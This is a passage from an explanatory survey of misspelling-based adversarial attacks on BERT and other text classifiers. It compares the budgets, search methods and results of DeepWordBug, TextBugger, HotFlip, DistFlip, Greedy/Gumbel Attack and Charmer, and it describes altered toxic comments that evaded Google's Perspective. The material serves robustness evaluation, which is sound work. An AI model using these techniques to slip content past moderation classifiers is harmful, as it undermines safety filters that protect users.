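The same BERT model gets very different scores from WordScoreAttack itself, depending on the budget.

| Words allowed | Tries per word | Most queries per review | Accuracy under attack |
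|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 60.6% without space edits, 58.6% with |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 60% |
| 40 | 4 | 160 | 26.6% |

A budget of ten words with four tries each gives almost the same accuracy as a budget of twenty words with one try each. The second budget allows half as many queries, but compensates by allowing twice as many misspellings.

The number of tries in the budget affects only how thoroughly the attack searches. The number of words also changes the perturbation set, because a review with 40 misspellings is outside a ten-word limit. The fall in accuracy from about 60 per cent at ten words to 26.6 per cent at forty therefore reflects both a larger perturbation set and a longer search.

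Varying only the number of tries shows whether the search is still missing failures. Jezabek and Singh varied it from one to four and found that accuracy fell faster with more tries. Searches with fewer tries therefore missed failures that the rules allowed. Nothing in the results suggests that the gains stop at four tries, so 26.6 per cent is probably well above the model's robust accuracy for 40 misspellings.

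A comparison with the 2019 results is stronger evidence of this. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, BERT scored 42.2 per cent under WordScoreAttack with up to ten misspelt words and no space edits. Pruthi and colleagues had reduced a BERT model's accuracy on the same task to 24.6 per cent with two edits. WordScoreAttack's rules also allow nearly all the pairs of edits available to their attack, apart from those with keyboard slips, so a complete search with up to ten misspelt words should have found at least about as many failures. Instead, accuracy under WordScoreAttack was 17.6 points higher.

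The two papers trained their models separately and probably tested different reviews, so the gap is only approximate. Keyboard slips are unlikely to explain much of it, since they added very little to the damage from insertions in the 2019 one-edit tests. Excluding low-frequency words may explain more, because a short review can depend on a single unusual adjective. But that exclusion is a shortcut in the search, and failures on rare words still count because people can read a misspelt rare word about as well as a misspelt common one.

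Attacking a fixed number of words is also a harsher test for short texts than for long ones, because ten words may be every editable word in a sentence but only a fifth of those in a longer review. With ten words and four tries, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.4 to 42.2 per cent on SST-2, whose reviews are single sentences, but only from 95.2 to 71.2 per cent on Yelp reviews with two labels. The difference between these results is therefore weak evidence about which task the model handles more robustly.

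### Whether heavily misspelt reviews are still valid

Jezabek and Singh say that they checked the attacked texts by hand and that a human reader can still classify them correctly "with a high probability". They give no figures for this check, such as the number of reviews, the number of readers or the rate of agreement, and they don't say which budget they used to produce the texts they checked.

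The budget makes a great difference here. The two attacked reviews printed in the paper are easy to read, but each has only six or seven misspellings in about 110 words. Reviews from the 40-word test must have had more. The attack broke 307 of 440 reviews, with an average of 83 queries per review. Even if all 133 survivors used the full 160 queries, the broken reviews must have averaged about 50. At four queries per word, that is enough for at least twelve words, and the description of the attack implies that it keeps a misspelling in each. Broken reviews therefore had at least twelve misspellings on average, and some may have had close to 40, which would be more than a third of the words.

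We can't rely much on the 2019 check with human readers for texts like these, because Pruthi and colleagues attacked their classifiers with only one or two edits per text. Each further edit can produce a different word, as when removing a space turns "not able" into "notable". WordScoreAttack also mostly misspells words that express an opinion, so its misspellings obscure more of the sentiment than the same number of random typos would.

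On the other hand, a long review usually repeats its verdict in several ways. A reader who has trouble with "supreb" can still rely on "masterful" or "love", even if those words also have a letter out of place. Most reviews with a dozen misspellings are probably still clear, but only a test with readers could confirm this.

Invalid reviews would make the model look less robust than it is, while failures the search misses make it look more robust. If a tenth of the 307 broken reviews were unreadable, counting them as correctly classified would raise the accuracy from 26.6 to about 33 per cent. An evaluator who uses the normal mode can limit the error from invalid reviews by capping the number of misspelt words at a level that readers have tested, and by having people label a sample of the broken reviews mixed with unaltered ones.

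## Other ways to save model calls: ranking, gradients and trained attackers

WordScoreAttack ranks words without querying the victim model, so it can waste tries on words that don't affect the model's output, such as "James" in the film review. Other attacks measure how much each word affects the model under test, or use the model's gradients to choose a letter and its replacement together. An attacker can also train a separate network to produce misspellings, so that most of the computation happens before the test begins.

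### Ranking words by the model's response

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced DeepWordBug. It starts with a word importance ranking, which orders the words of a text by their estimated effect on the model's answer. The simplest of its four scores, Replace-1, is the fall in the model's confidence when an "unknown" marker takes the place of one word:

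$$\mathrm{score}(x_i)=F(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n)-F(x_1,\dots,\text{unknown},\dots,x_n)$$

Here *F* is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95 per cent to the review about downbeat darkness being positive. That probability falls to 70 per cent without "triumph" and to 90 without "beautiful", but rises to 97 without "downbeat". The scores are 25, 5 and −2 points, so the attack misspells "triumph" first.

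The other scores use only part of the text. The head score compares the model's output on the text before a word with its output when the word is included. The tail score does the same with the text after the word. The combined score adds the two, with a weight the attacker sets.

DeepWordBug then takes the highest-ranked words and gives each a random swap, substitution, deletion or insertion until it reaches a limit on edit distance. It does not query the model between edits. With Replace-1, a text of *n* words takes about *n* + 2 queries: one for the original, one for each word and one to check whether the finished text changes the model's prediction. A 110-word review, about as long as those Jezabek and Singh printed, takes 112 queries.

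Gao and colleagues tested the scores on eight text datasets, allowing an edit distance of up to 30. The table shows the average drop in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| How the attack chose what to alter | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Size of the gradient | 16.5 | 22.1 |
| Head score | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Combined score | 64.4 | 30.4 |
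| Replace-1 | 63.0 | 48.6 |
| Tail score | 68.1 | 31.8 |

A convolutional neural network (CNN) looks for patterns in short stretches of neighbouring characters. Replace-1 worked best on it, while the head score did no better than chance. Gao and colleagues designed the head score for networks that read a text in order, which may explain the difference.

The figure of 16.5 for gradients is probably too low. For the news dataset AG's News, the published table lists a drop in accuracy from 90.5 to 48.5 per cent as a 10.13 per cent decrease. If those accuracies are right, the decrease is 46.4 per cent and the average rises to about 21, still far below the average for Replace-1.

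The number of queries depends on whether the attack ranks words or characters. The news items average 41 words but 603 characters, so the attack on the CNN, which ranks single characters, needs about fifteen times as many queries per item as an attack that ranks words.

The edit limit is very loose for texts this short. Thirty edits can misspell three quarters of the words in an average news item, and people probably couldn't read the result easily. DeepWordBug also doesn't protect first letters or short words. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' examples, it changes "poised" to "Loised" and "us" to "Gs", and Pruthi and colleagues' rules would permit neither change.

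### What the ranking costs and what it misses

Unlike a corpus ranking, DeepWordBug's ranking depends on the particular text, so it can rank "expected" highly in "I expected far more from this director", where the word conveys the complaint. It also needs no labelled corpus. But it uses queries before the attack tries any misspellings. With a limit of 160 queries and a review of 110 words, only about 50 queries remain for misspellings, while WordScoreAttack can use all 160.

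Per-text rankings helped much more on programming questions than on film reviews in Marzban and colleagues' tests, so whether they are worthwhile depends on the task. Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of model calls that ranking takes. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) looks for a compromise between BinarySelect, an efficient way of selecting words, and GreedySelect, a more effective one.

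Removing a word can also affect a model differently from misspelling it. For a model that replaces every misspelling with "unknown", Replace-1 measures almost exactly the effect of a misspelling, which is why Gao and colleagues found that the type of edit made little difference to their word-level LSTM. BERT splits a misspelling into fragments, and these may push it towards the wrong answer more strongly than the word's absence would. A word with a low score can therefore have one very damaging misspelling, which an exhaustive search would find but a ranked attack may never try.

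### Choosing the best of several misspellings

DeepWordBug makes one random misspelling of each chosen word and keeps it whether or not it helps. TextBugger, from Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, tests several and keeps the best. Its black-box version works as follows:

1. Query the model on each sentence separately. Discard sentences whose label differs from that of the whole text, and start with the one that the model labels most confidently.
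2. Delete each word of that sentence in turn and rank the words by the fall in confidence.
3. Make up to five altered versions of the top word, query the model on each, and keep the one that lowers its confidence most.
4. Stop if the answer is wrong. Otherwise go on to the next word, and then to the next sentence.

Four of the five alterations are spelling changes: inserting a space, deleting an inner letter, swapping two inner letters, and replacing a character with a keyboard neighbour or a lookalike, such as "0" for "o". The fifth replaces the word with one of similar meaning. The attack stops if the similarity between the original and altered texts, as measured by a separate model, falls to 0.8 or below.

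In a review of ten sentences with 20 words each, an attack that changes the answer after altering four words in the first sentence attacked uses 10 queries on sentences, 20 on deletions and 20 on altered words, or 50 in total. Ranking all 200 words would take 200 queries before the attack tried any misspelling. Li and colleagues describe the number of queries as growing more slowly than the length of the text, but this holds only when the attack succeeds early. If every sentence keeps the label and the attack fails on all of them without reaching the similarity limit, it makes 10 + 200 + 1,000 = 1,210 queries.

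The sentence filter can also make TextBugger miss failures. In "The plot is thin. I loved it anyway", a model may label the first sentence negative and the whole review positive. TextBugger then never alters "thin", even if misspelling it would change the review's label.

Li and colleagues compared TextBugger with DeepWordBug on ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial online services. On IMDb reviews, TextBugger's success rate against Google's service was 70.1 per cent and DeepWordBug's was 43.6 per cent. Against Microsoft's service, the rates were 100 and 56.3 per cent. TextBugger's changes had little effect on human readers, who gave the original label to 94.9 per cent of its altered texts and 95.5 per cent of unaltered ones.

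The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of testing several misspellings. TextBugger may also use lookalike characters and synonyms, and it continues until it succeeds or the text differs too much from the original, while DeepWordBug altered a fixed 10 per cent of the words. But TextBugger altered fewer than 9 per cent on average against every classifier, so its advantage didn't come from altering more of the text. Choosing the best alteration probably explains much of the gap.

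The published comparison gives seconds per text, not the number of queries. TextBugger was 5 to 15 times faster on IMDb reviews, with a median of about 7. On short reviews averaging 32 words, the median speedup was only about 3.5 times. We would expect this if much of the speedup comes from skipping sentences, because short reviews have few to skip.

### Ranking every letter change with one gradient

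TextBugger still needs a query for each word it ranks and each alteration it tests. An attacker with access to the model's internals can estimate the effect of every possible letter replacement at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do this for models that read text character by character.

Such a model receives each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the letter present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing the letter *a* at position *i* with *b* subtracts 1 from one entry and adds 1 to another. Call this change *v*, and let *J*(*x*, *y*) be the model's loss, which rises as its confidence in the correct label *y* falls. A first-order approximation treats the loss as a straight line near the current text:

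$$J(x+v,y)\approx J(x,y)+\nabla_xJ(x,y)\cdot v$$

Only two entries of *v* differ from zero, so the estimated rise in the loss is just the gradient entry for the new character minus the entry for the old one:

$$\nabla_xJ(x,y)\cdot v=\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

A forward pass, which computes the model's answer as usual, gives the loss. A backward pass then gives every gradient entry, including those for characters that are not in the text. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 96, these two passes are enough to rank all 200 × 95 = 19,000 replacements by their estimated effect on the loss. Measuring each effect exactly would take 19,000 queries.

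Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the last letter of "mood" the gradient entries are 0.2 for "d", 1.5 for "P" and 0.9 for "k". Subtracting the entry for "d" gives an estimated rise in loss of 1.3 for "P" and 0.7 for "k", so HotFlip selects "mooP". In a real test on a news item about the South African township of Soweto, this misspelling changed the model's prediction from "World" with 57 per cent confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95 per cent.

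To make several edits, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step and recalculates the gradient for each. With a beam of width *b* and *r* edits, it needs on the order of *br* forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring every replacement exactly would take about *brL*|*V*| queries for a text of *L* characters and an alphabet of |*V*| characters.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier with a beam of 10, changing at most 10 per cent of the characters. They rejected any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, such as "loved" to "lived". The attack fooled the model on more than 90 per cent of items, even when they counted only wrong answers given with 90 per cent confidence. With that threshold lowered to 50 per cent, the attack changed an average of 4.18 per cent of the characters, or about eight in a text of 200. People's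 median accuracy fell only from 87.49 per cent on the original texts to 85.71 per cent on the altered ones.

### When the linear estimate errs

The estimate can be badly wrong about the size of an effect and still rank the edits correctly. A model with two labels that is 98.2 per cent confident in the right one has log-odds of 4, where the slope of the loss is only 0.018. If an edit lowers the log-odds by 6, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.11, but the true rise is 2.11. For an edit that lowers them by 3, the estimate is 0.05 and the true rise is 0.30. Both estimates are far too low, but they put the two edits in the right order. If the log-odds were a weighted sum of the inputs, the order would be right for every pair of edits.

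HotFlip's order can also be wrong because neural networks are not weighted sums. HotFlip estimates the effect of replacing a letter from the gradient, which describes only the effect of a tiny change. Many units in a network output zero until their input passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the gradient through the unit is zero, even if a new letter would raise the input enough to change the model's answer. HotFlip would then rank that letter too low.

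*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence of how much it helps to check the gradient's estimates by running the model. Its variant HotFlip+ uses the gradient to discard unpromising replacements, then runs the model on many of the rest to measure their real effect. HotFlip+ needed 3.2 replacements on average to make a model misclassify a toxic comment. Ordinary HotFlip needed 4.5, although it kept ten partial solutions at each step and HotFlip+ kept only three.

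An evaluator can easily catch false successes by running the model on the finished text. This check doesn't find the failures that HotFlip missed, so accuracy under HotFlip is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Insertions and deletions are harder to estimate than replacements. HotFlip gives each letter of a word a fixed slot, so inserting a letter after the "b" of "beautiful" changes nine slots, one for the new letter and eight for the letters that move right. The straight-line approximation is less reliable for such a large change. The method adds up the nine estimates and divides by √18 to make the total comparable with a single replacement. The attack used replacements about 80 per cent of the time and deletions twice as often as insertions, but this may partly reflect the scaling rather than the harm each type of edit does.

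The method is much less suited to models that read word fragments, such as BERT. The gradient at the position of "beautiful" can estimate the effect of replacing it with any other single token in the vocabulary, such as "terrible". But a misspelling usually splits the word into several fragments, which also moves every later token to a new position. The gradient has no entry for that change, so it can't rank most of the misspellings that the evaluator wants to test.

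HotFlip can also replace whole words, but this doesn't test robustness to misspellings. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on a word-level sentiment model, allowing only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. They found 41 adversarial examples, or 2 per cent of the correctly classified texts. For misspellings of BERT's input, a more natural use of gradients is to find the influential words and then query the model on misspellings of them, as the white-box version of TextBugger does.

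### Training a network to imitate HotFlip

HotFlip starts its search from scratch for every text, even if it has already found hundreds of misspellings of the same insult. Gil and colleagues trained a network, DistFlip, to reproduce HotFlip's edits without running the search.

They first trained a model to detect toxic comments, using 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. They then ran HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in the training set until the model gave each a toxicity probability below 15 per cent. Each replacement became one training example, consisting of the text before the replacement, the position HotFlip chose and the new character.

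DistFlip takes only the sequence of characters as input, without gradients or the victim's output. A bidirectional LSTM processes the characters and passes its result at each position to two small prediction networks. One scores each position as a place to make a replacement, and the other scores 96 possible replacement characters for each position. Training penalises errors in both. During an attack, DistFlip picks the highest-scoring position and replaces its character with the highest-scoring one for that position. To make another edit, it runs again on the altered text.

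Gil and colleagues trained three versions, each on the output of a different HotFlip search, and counted how many replacements each attack needed to change the model's answer.

| Attack | All toxic comments | Without repeated profanities (85%) | Time per attack, DistFlip+ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| HotFlip, beam 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip, beam 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
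| HotFlip, beam 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| DistFlip+ (trained on HotFlip+) | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |
| DistFlip-10 (trained on beam 10) | 7.5 | 2.27 | 1.48 |
| DistFlip-5 (trained on beam 5) | 8.6 | 2.30 | 1.7 |
| Random replacements | 56.0 | 24.57 | not given |

DistFlip+ was 19 to 39 times faster than the two wider beam searches and needed only slightly more replacements. The increase in replacements comes entirely from the 15 per cent of comments that mostly repeat profanities. On the other comments, DistFlip+ needed fewer replacements than HotFlip with a beam of 10. Learning from the most compute-intensive search evidently helped, since the versions trained on weaker searches did worse.

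These times exclude generating the training data, which we can estimate from the published figures. One DistFlip replacement takes 12 milliseconds, and HotFlip+ is 168.8 times slower, or about 2 seconds per replacement. DistFlip+ was trained on 46,000 HotFlip+ replacements, which take about 26 hours to generate at that rate. The 64,000 replacements used to train DistFlip-5 take about four and a half hours.

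An attack takes about 0.06 seconds with DistFlip+ and 2.3 seconds with HotFlip using a beam of 10. DistFlip+ would therefore have to attack about 41,000 comments to save as much time as it took to produce its training data, not counting the time to train the network. An evaluator with 500 test texts would do better to run HotFlip directly. DistFlip makes more sense for someone who needs a very large number of misspelt texts, for example to train a more robust model.

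It can also attack a model whose internals are hidden, because the attacker can use another model as a stand-in. Gil and colleagues altered 136 toxic comments until their own model no longer called them toxic, then submitted them to Perspective, Google's public toxicity-scoring service. Perspective stopped labelling 42 per cent of them toxic, after an average of five replacements. That figure includes comments that moved only to "uncertain", a score between 0.3 and 0.7. In a separate check, annotators called 87.6 per cent of attacked comments toxic, compared with 89.8 per cent of unaltered toxic ones.

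### A slow attack and a fast one in the same framework

DistFlip learns to copy another attack, so the quality of its training examples limits how well it works. An attacker's network can also learn directly from the victim model's outputs. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents one attack that queries the victim many times and another that trains networks to replace those queries. Both choose *k* positions in a text and then choose what to put there.

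Greedy Attack makes both choices by querying. It blanks out each of the *d* words in turn and selects the *k* whose absence does most damage. At each selected position, it tries every entry in a list of replacements and keeps the best. This takes about

$$d+k\,|W'|$$

queries, where |*W′*| is the length of the list. Film reviews in the test averaged 326 words and the list had 500, so replacing two words takes about 1,300 queries.

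Gumbel Attack trains one network to choose the positions and another to choose the replacements. The difficulty is that picking one word out of 326 is an all-or-nothing choice, which has no gradient to learn from. The "Gumbel trick" substitutes a set of weights that behaves almost like a random pick:

$$C_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_i+\varepsilon_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log p_j+\varepsilon_j)/\tau\big)},\qquad \varepsilon_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$$

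Here *pᵢ* is the network's current probability of choosing word *i*, and *uᵢ* is a random number between 0 and 1. When the temperature *τ* is low, nearly all the weight falls on one word, but the weights still change smoothly with the probabilities. Training can therefore backpropagate the victim's gradient through the weights and adjust the network toward choices that fool the victim more often. After training, the attack can produce an altered text without querying the victim.

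With two words replaced per review, Greedy Attack lowered the victim model's accuracy by 75 per cent, while the faster Gumbel Attack lowered it by 25 per cent. Both used the same list of 500 replacement words, which makes this a fairer comparison of search methods than most in this literature.

The later journal version, *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), restricts Greedy Attack to replacements with similar meanings. In a test that kept altering words until the victim model's answer changed, Greedy Attack needed an average of 2.12 words per review, compared with 25.8 for DeepWordBug. Part of the gap arises because DeepWordBug turns a word into an "unknown" marker, while Greedy Attack can replace it with a word that points to the opposite label.

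For that reason, the results on film reviews are weak evidence about misspellings. In one example from 2018, a "subtle" allusion becomes a "worst" one, which a reader could fairly take as a change of opinion. The attacks on a character-level news classifier are more relevant. Greedy Attack reduced that model's accuracy to the level of random guessing by replacing five characters. Gumbel Attack lowered it by 46 per cent by replacing ten, while people's accuracy on the successfully attacked texts fell only from 93.3 to 91.2 per cent.

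Setting up Gumbel Attack also takes many model calls. In the 2018 version, each network trained on 25,000 film reviews for two rounds, which required at least 100,000 forward and backward passes through the victim in all. The replacement network also had a preliminary round on 1,000 reviews that used the victim's output for every listed word at each chosen position. With two positions, that adds a million calls. By this rough count, training takes as many passes through the victim as running Greedy Attack on more than 800 reviews. Yang and colleagues found Gumbel Attack the fastest method even with training time included, but they spread that time over whole test sets, and the film-review set alone has 25,000 texts.

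An evaluator must also choose the number of altered positions before training the attack, so results for one, two and five edits require three separate training runs.

### Random typos and ready-made misspellings

The test that uses the fewest model calls makes random typos and queries the model once on each altered text. It needs no gradients, probabilities or training. One method in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) alters characters at a rate of 0.1 in each round, using keyboard slips, deletions and swaps. At that rate, a seven-letter word has about a 52 per cent chance of at least one typo.

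Damaging misspellings are usually too rare to find by random sampling. In the DistFlip test, random replacements needed 56 edits, more than ten times as many as HotFlip with a beam of 10, and few comments would remain readable after that many. When Li and colleagues randomly altered 10 per cent of the words in reviews, they fooled their three sentiment models at most 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with at least 80 per cent for the white-box version of TextBugger.

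Random typos do give a fair estimate of the model's average accuracy on text with that kind of noise. This average may be what matters to a company whose customers type carelessly, provided the random typos resemble real ones. That is doubtful if every letter is equally likely to be mistyped.

A ready-made adversarial test set also takes one query per text. Someone attacks one model and saves the misspelt texts, and other evaluators run them on their own models. This assumes that misspellings transfer, meaning that those that fool one model also fool another.

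The evidence that these texts transfer between models is mixed. Gao and colleagues passed DeepWordBug's texts between word-level LSTMs, and accuracy fell from around 90 per cent to between 20 and 50. Those models share a design and treat nearly every misspelling as "unknown", so good transfer is unsurprising. Li and colleagues tried three different kinds of model on IMDb reviews. Direct attacks succeeded 87 to 95 per cent of the time, but texts made for one model fooled another only 14.5 to 28.9 per cent of the time. If the rates refer to comparable sets of reviews, reused texts caused between a sixth and a third as many failures as direct attacks.

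Transfer to BERT from an older word-level model may be even worse, because misspellings made for such a model only need to make the important words unrecognisable. They are not chosen to break into misleading fragments. Some researchers now design attacks, such as *SEP-Attack*, specifically for transfer.

If a fixed set contains only the texts on which the original attack succeeded, a new model's score on it does not estimate accuracy across the whole test collection. The evaluator should also run the unaltered versions, since the new model may get some of those wrong too. A published set also loses its value once developers train on it, because a model can learn those particular misspellings and remain vulnerable to others.

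### The costs side by side

The table shows the number of queries needed to produce and check one altered text. "Probabilities" means the attacker must see the model's confidence, and "labels" means the attacker needs only the model's answer.

| Method | Access to the victim | Queries per text | Set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordScoreAttack | Probabilities | None to rank; at most words × tries, such as 40 × 4 = 160 | Word counts from a labelled corpus |
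| DeepWordBug | Probabilities | About one per word, or two with the combined score | None |
| TextBugger, black-box | Probabilities | One per sentence, one per word in each sentence attacked, up to five per altered word | Word vectors and a similarity model |
| HotFlip | Gradients | About *br* forward and *br* backward passes | None |
| DistFlip | None to produce the text; labels to check it | One | A stand-in model, 46,000 to 64,000 HotFlip replacements, and training |
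| Greedy Attack | Probabilities | About *d* + *k*\|*W′*\|, or 1,300 for two words in a film review | A list of replacements |
| Gumbel Attack | Gradients in training; labels to check the text | One | Two networks, and about 1.1 million calls in the film-review test |
| Random typos | Labels | One per altered text | None |
| Ready-made set | Labels | One | An earlier attack on another model |

Both trained attackers can use more queries if the evaluator wants the smallest successful alteration. DistFlip, for instance, then has to query the model after every replacement to find when the answer first changes, which takes about five queries per toxic comment instead of one.

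## What stronger searches find

Researchers can measure how much a low-compute attack overstates robust accuracy by running a more thorough search over the same perturbation set and counting the extra failures. Yoo and colleagues did this for several common search methods. Their attacks replaced words with synonyms rather than misspelling them, so the results show how the searches compare, but not how many misspellings a model withstands.

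### Changing only the search

Every search used the same list of permitted replacements, could alter each word at most once, and had no limit on queries or on the number of altered words. Ranking goes through the words once and makes the most damaging replacement for each, while greedy and beam search reconsider all the unaltered words after every replacement.

The other two searches each keep a population of 60 altered texts for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the genetic algorithm combines pairs of texts, favouring the most damaging, and then replaces one randomly chosen word in each new text with the best substitute. Particle swarm optimisation makes a random replacement in each text, then combines the text with its best earlier version and with the best text in the population.

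The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp reviews. The replacements came from a word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. *W* is the number of words, *T* the number of replacements per word, *b* the beam width, *p* the population size and *g* the number of rounds.

| Search | Queries grow with | Success rate | Average queries |
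|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | *WT* | 29.9% | 61 |
| Ranking ("unknown" marker) | *WT* | 33.2% | 187 |
| Genetic algorithm | *gpT* | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Greedy | *W*²*T* | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam, *b* = 8 | *bW*²*T* | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm | *gpWT* | 47.2% | 20,279 |

With no limit on edits, greedy search may go through all the words once for every word it alters, so the number of queries can grow with the square of the review's length. The query averages in the table cover only successful attacks. A failed attack runs until no options remain, so testing a whole set of reviews probably takes more queries per review than the table suggests.

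Ranking broke 70 per cent as many reviews as particle swarm with less than 1 per cent of the queries. Random order did nearly as well as ranking, breaking 63 per cent as many reviews as particle swarm, because without a limit on altered words both methods eventually reach every word in the review. The order mainly affects how many words they alter. On reviews that every search broke, random order altered 8.2 per cent of the words, ranking 6.5 per cent and greedy search 3.4 per cent.

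Misspelling tests usually limit the number of edits. Such a limit would hurt ranking more than it would hurt greedy search, so the gap between the two would probably be wider than the 6.3 points in the table.

The share of failures that ranking misses also depends heavily on the permitted replacements. When the replacements for the same Yelp reviews came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, ranking succeeded on 55.3 per cent and particle swarm on 74.9. With HowNet, another such database, ranking succeeded on 92.3 per cent and particle swarm on 96.6. On short film reviews with HowNet, the rates were 53.6 and 82.4 per cent. An evaluator therefore can't correct the result of a low-compute attack by subtracting a standard amount. Particle swarm isn't exhaustive either, so its success rates may also be too low.

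### Which search leads at each budget

Yoo and colleagues also compared success rates at budgets of up to 20,000 queries per Yelp review and 3,000 per text on two datasets of shorter texts. With a very small budget, random order does better than ranking, because ranking uses one query on each word before it tries any replacement. As the budget grows, ranking overtakes random order, and greedy and beam search eventually overtake ranking. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm lag behind on both sets of reviews.

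On the Yelp reviews, greedy search matches ranking's best success rate by 5,100 queries per review, and probably much earlier. Its successful attacks averaged 810 queries, so at most 16 per cent of them can have needed more than 5,100. The other 84 per cent are enough for a success rate of 33.2 per cent, the highest that ranking reaches.

For misspellings, the crossing should come later, because each word has far more candidates. In a review with 50 editable words like "beautiful", each with 258 permitted edits, greedy search needs 12,900 queries to choose its first edit. Ranking needs 308 queries, 50 to order the words and 258 to try every misspelling of the top one.

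Ranking the words doesn't always work better than greedy search at small query budgets. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. With embedding-based replacements, greedy search succeeded on 19.8 per cent of the pairs with an average of 7 queries, while ranking succeeded on 19.3 per cent with 22. Presumably so few replacements passed the rules that trying them all took fewer queries than ranking the words.

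Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for texts longer than a few sentences. They advise against the genetic algorithm, which used more queries than beam search with a width of eight in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one.

### How Charmer searches for single-character edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed Charmer to make greedy search practical for character edits. It ranks positions in the text and tries every character only at the most promising ones. A text *S* with |*S*| characters has 2|*S*| + 1 positions, counting each character, each gap between characters and the two ends, so the word "good" has nine.

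For each edit, Charmer goes through these steps:

1. Put a test character, normally a space, in each position in turn and query the model. In a gap this inserts a space, and on a letter it replaces the letter. If the position already holds a space, delete it.
2. Keep the *n* positions where this did the most damage.
3. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet, and also try deleting the character there.
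4. Keep the single most damaging edit. Stop if the model's answer is now wrong. Otherwise, return to the first step with the altered text, until the limit on edits is reached.

Charmer measures damage by subtracting the model's score for the correct label from its highest score for any other label, so it needs access to the scores. Each edit takes about

$$(2|S|+1)+n(|\Gamma|+1)$$

queries, where |Γ| is the size of the alphabet. The AG-News dataset uses 82 different characters. For an item of 250 characters and the default *n* = 20, one edit takes 501 + 20 × 83 = 2,161 queries. Trying every character at every position would take 501 × 83 = 41,583.

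DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words only once. Charmer ranks the positions again after every edit, so it can adjust when one misspelling makes another part of the text more important.

### What Charmer loses by trying fewer positions

Charmer can miss a position where a space does little harm but another character would do a lot. To measure the effect, Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked BERT on SST-2, whose reviews have an average of 214 positions. They allowed one edit per review and varied *n* from 1 to 70, then also ran the attack with every position included. Success kept rising with *n*, but only slowly above 20, so they made 20 the default. With the 55 characters used in that dataset, attacking an average review takes about 1,330 queries at *n* = 20 and about 12,000 with every position.

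At every value of *n*, the ranking gave a much higher success rate than choosing the same number of positions at random, and it added only about a quarter of a second per review.

The paper's main comparison allows several edits. Charmer-Fast is the same attack with *n* = 1. Against BERT, reducing *n* from 20 to 1 made no difference on two of the five datasets, where both versions succeeded on every text. The success rate fell by 2.7 points on AG-News and, on the sentence-pair tasks, by 3.0 points on QNLI and 7.5 points on RTE.

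These differences understate what a narrower search loses, because the attack can make up for a poor edit by adding another. On AG-News, Charmer-Fast needed an average edit distance of 4.85, compared with 3.68 for Charmer. Under a limit of three or four edits, many of the attacks that succeeded by adding edits would fail.

### Results on news items

AG-News asks the model to sort news items into four topics. The table shows how the character-level attacks performed against BERT on 1,000 items.

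| Attack | Success rate | Average edit distance | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 50.9% | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' attack | 90.0% | 6.3 | 49.5 |
| Charmer-Fast | 95.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 8.7 |

An evaluator who relied on DeepWordBug would conclude that about 40 per cent of the correctly classified items survive character edits, but only 1.5 per cent survive Charmer. Charmer-Fast also did better than Pruthi and colleagues' attack while taking about a sixteenth of the time.

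The times come from one fast graphics processor, and Charmer tests many candidates per batch, so the times are a poor guide to cost for someone who pays for each query. If the average edit distance is close to the number of rounds, the formula implies that Charmer needs about 8,000 queries to break a 250-character item and Charmer-Fast needs about 2,800.

### How much of the gap comes from the rules

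The attacks in the table search different perturbation sets. Pruthi and colleagues' attack leaves short words and the first and last letters of words unchanged, uses only lowercase letters and never edits a word twice. Charmer can change any character to any of the 82 in the dataset, including digits and punctuation, and can edit the same word repeatedly, with up to 20 edits per news item. DeepWordBug and TextBugger also lack Pruthi and colleagues' restrictions but have others.

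A test on SST-2 gives some idea of how much these restrictions matter. When Charmer could edit freely, it succeeded on every review that BERT had classified correctly. Under the restrictions it succeeded on 96.7 per cent, compared with 90.9 per cent for Pruthi and colleagues' attack. The restrictions therefore account for a little over a third of the 9.1-point gap between the two attacks.

The other 5.7 points aren't purely the result of better search. Pruthi and colleagues' attack can replace a letter only with its neighbours on the keyboard, and the two attacks may have had different limits on the number of edits. There is no similar test for AG-News, so we can't divide up the gap there. The edit distances aren't quite comparable either, because each swap in Pruthi and colleagues' attack adds two to the distance.

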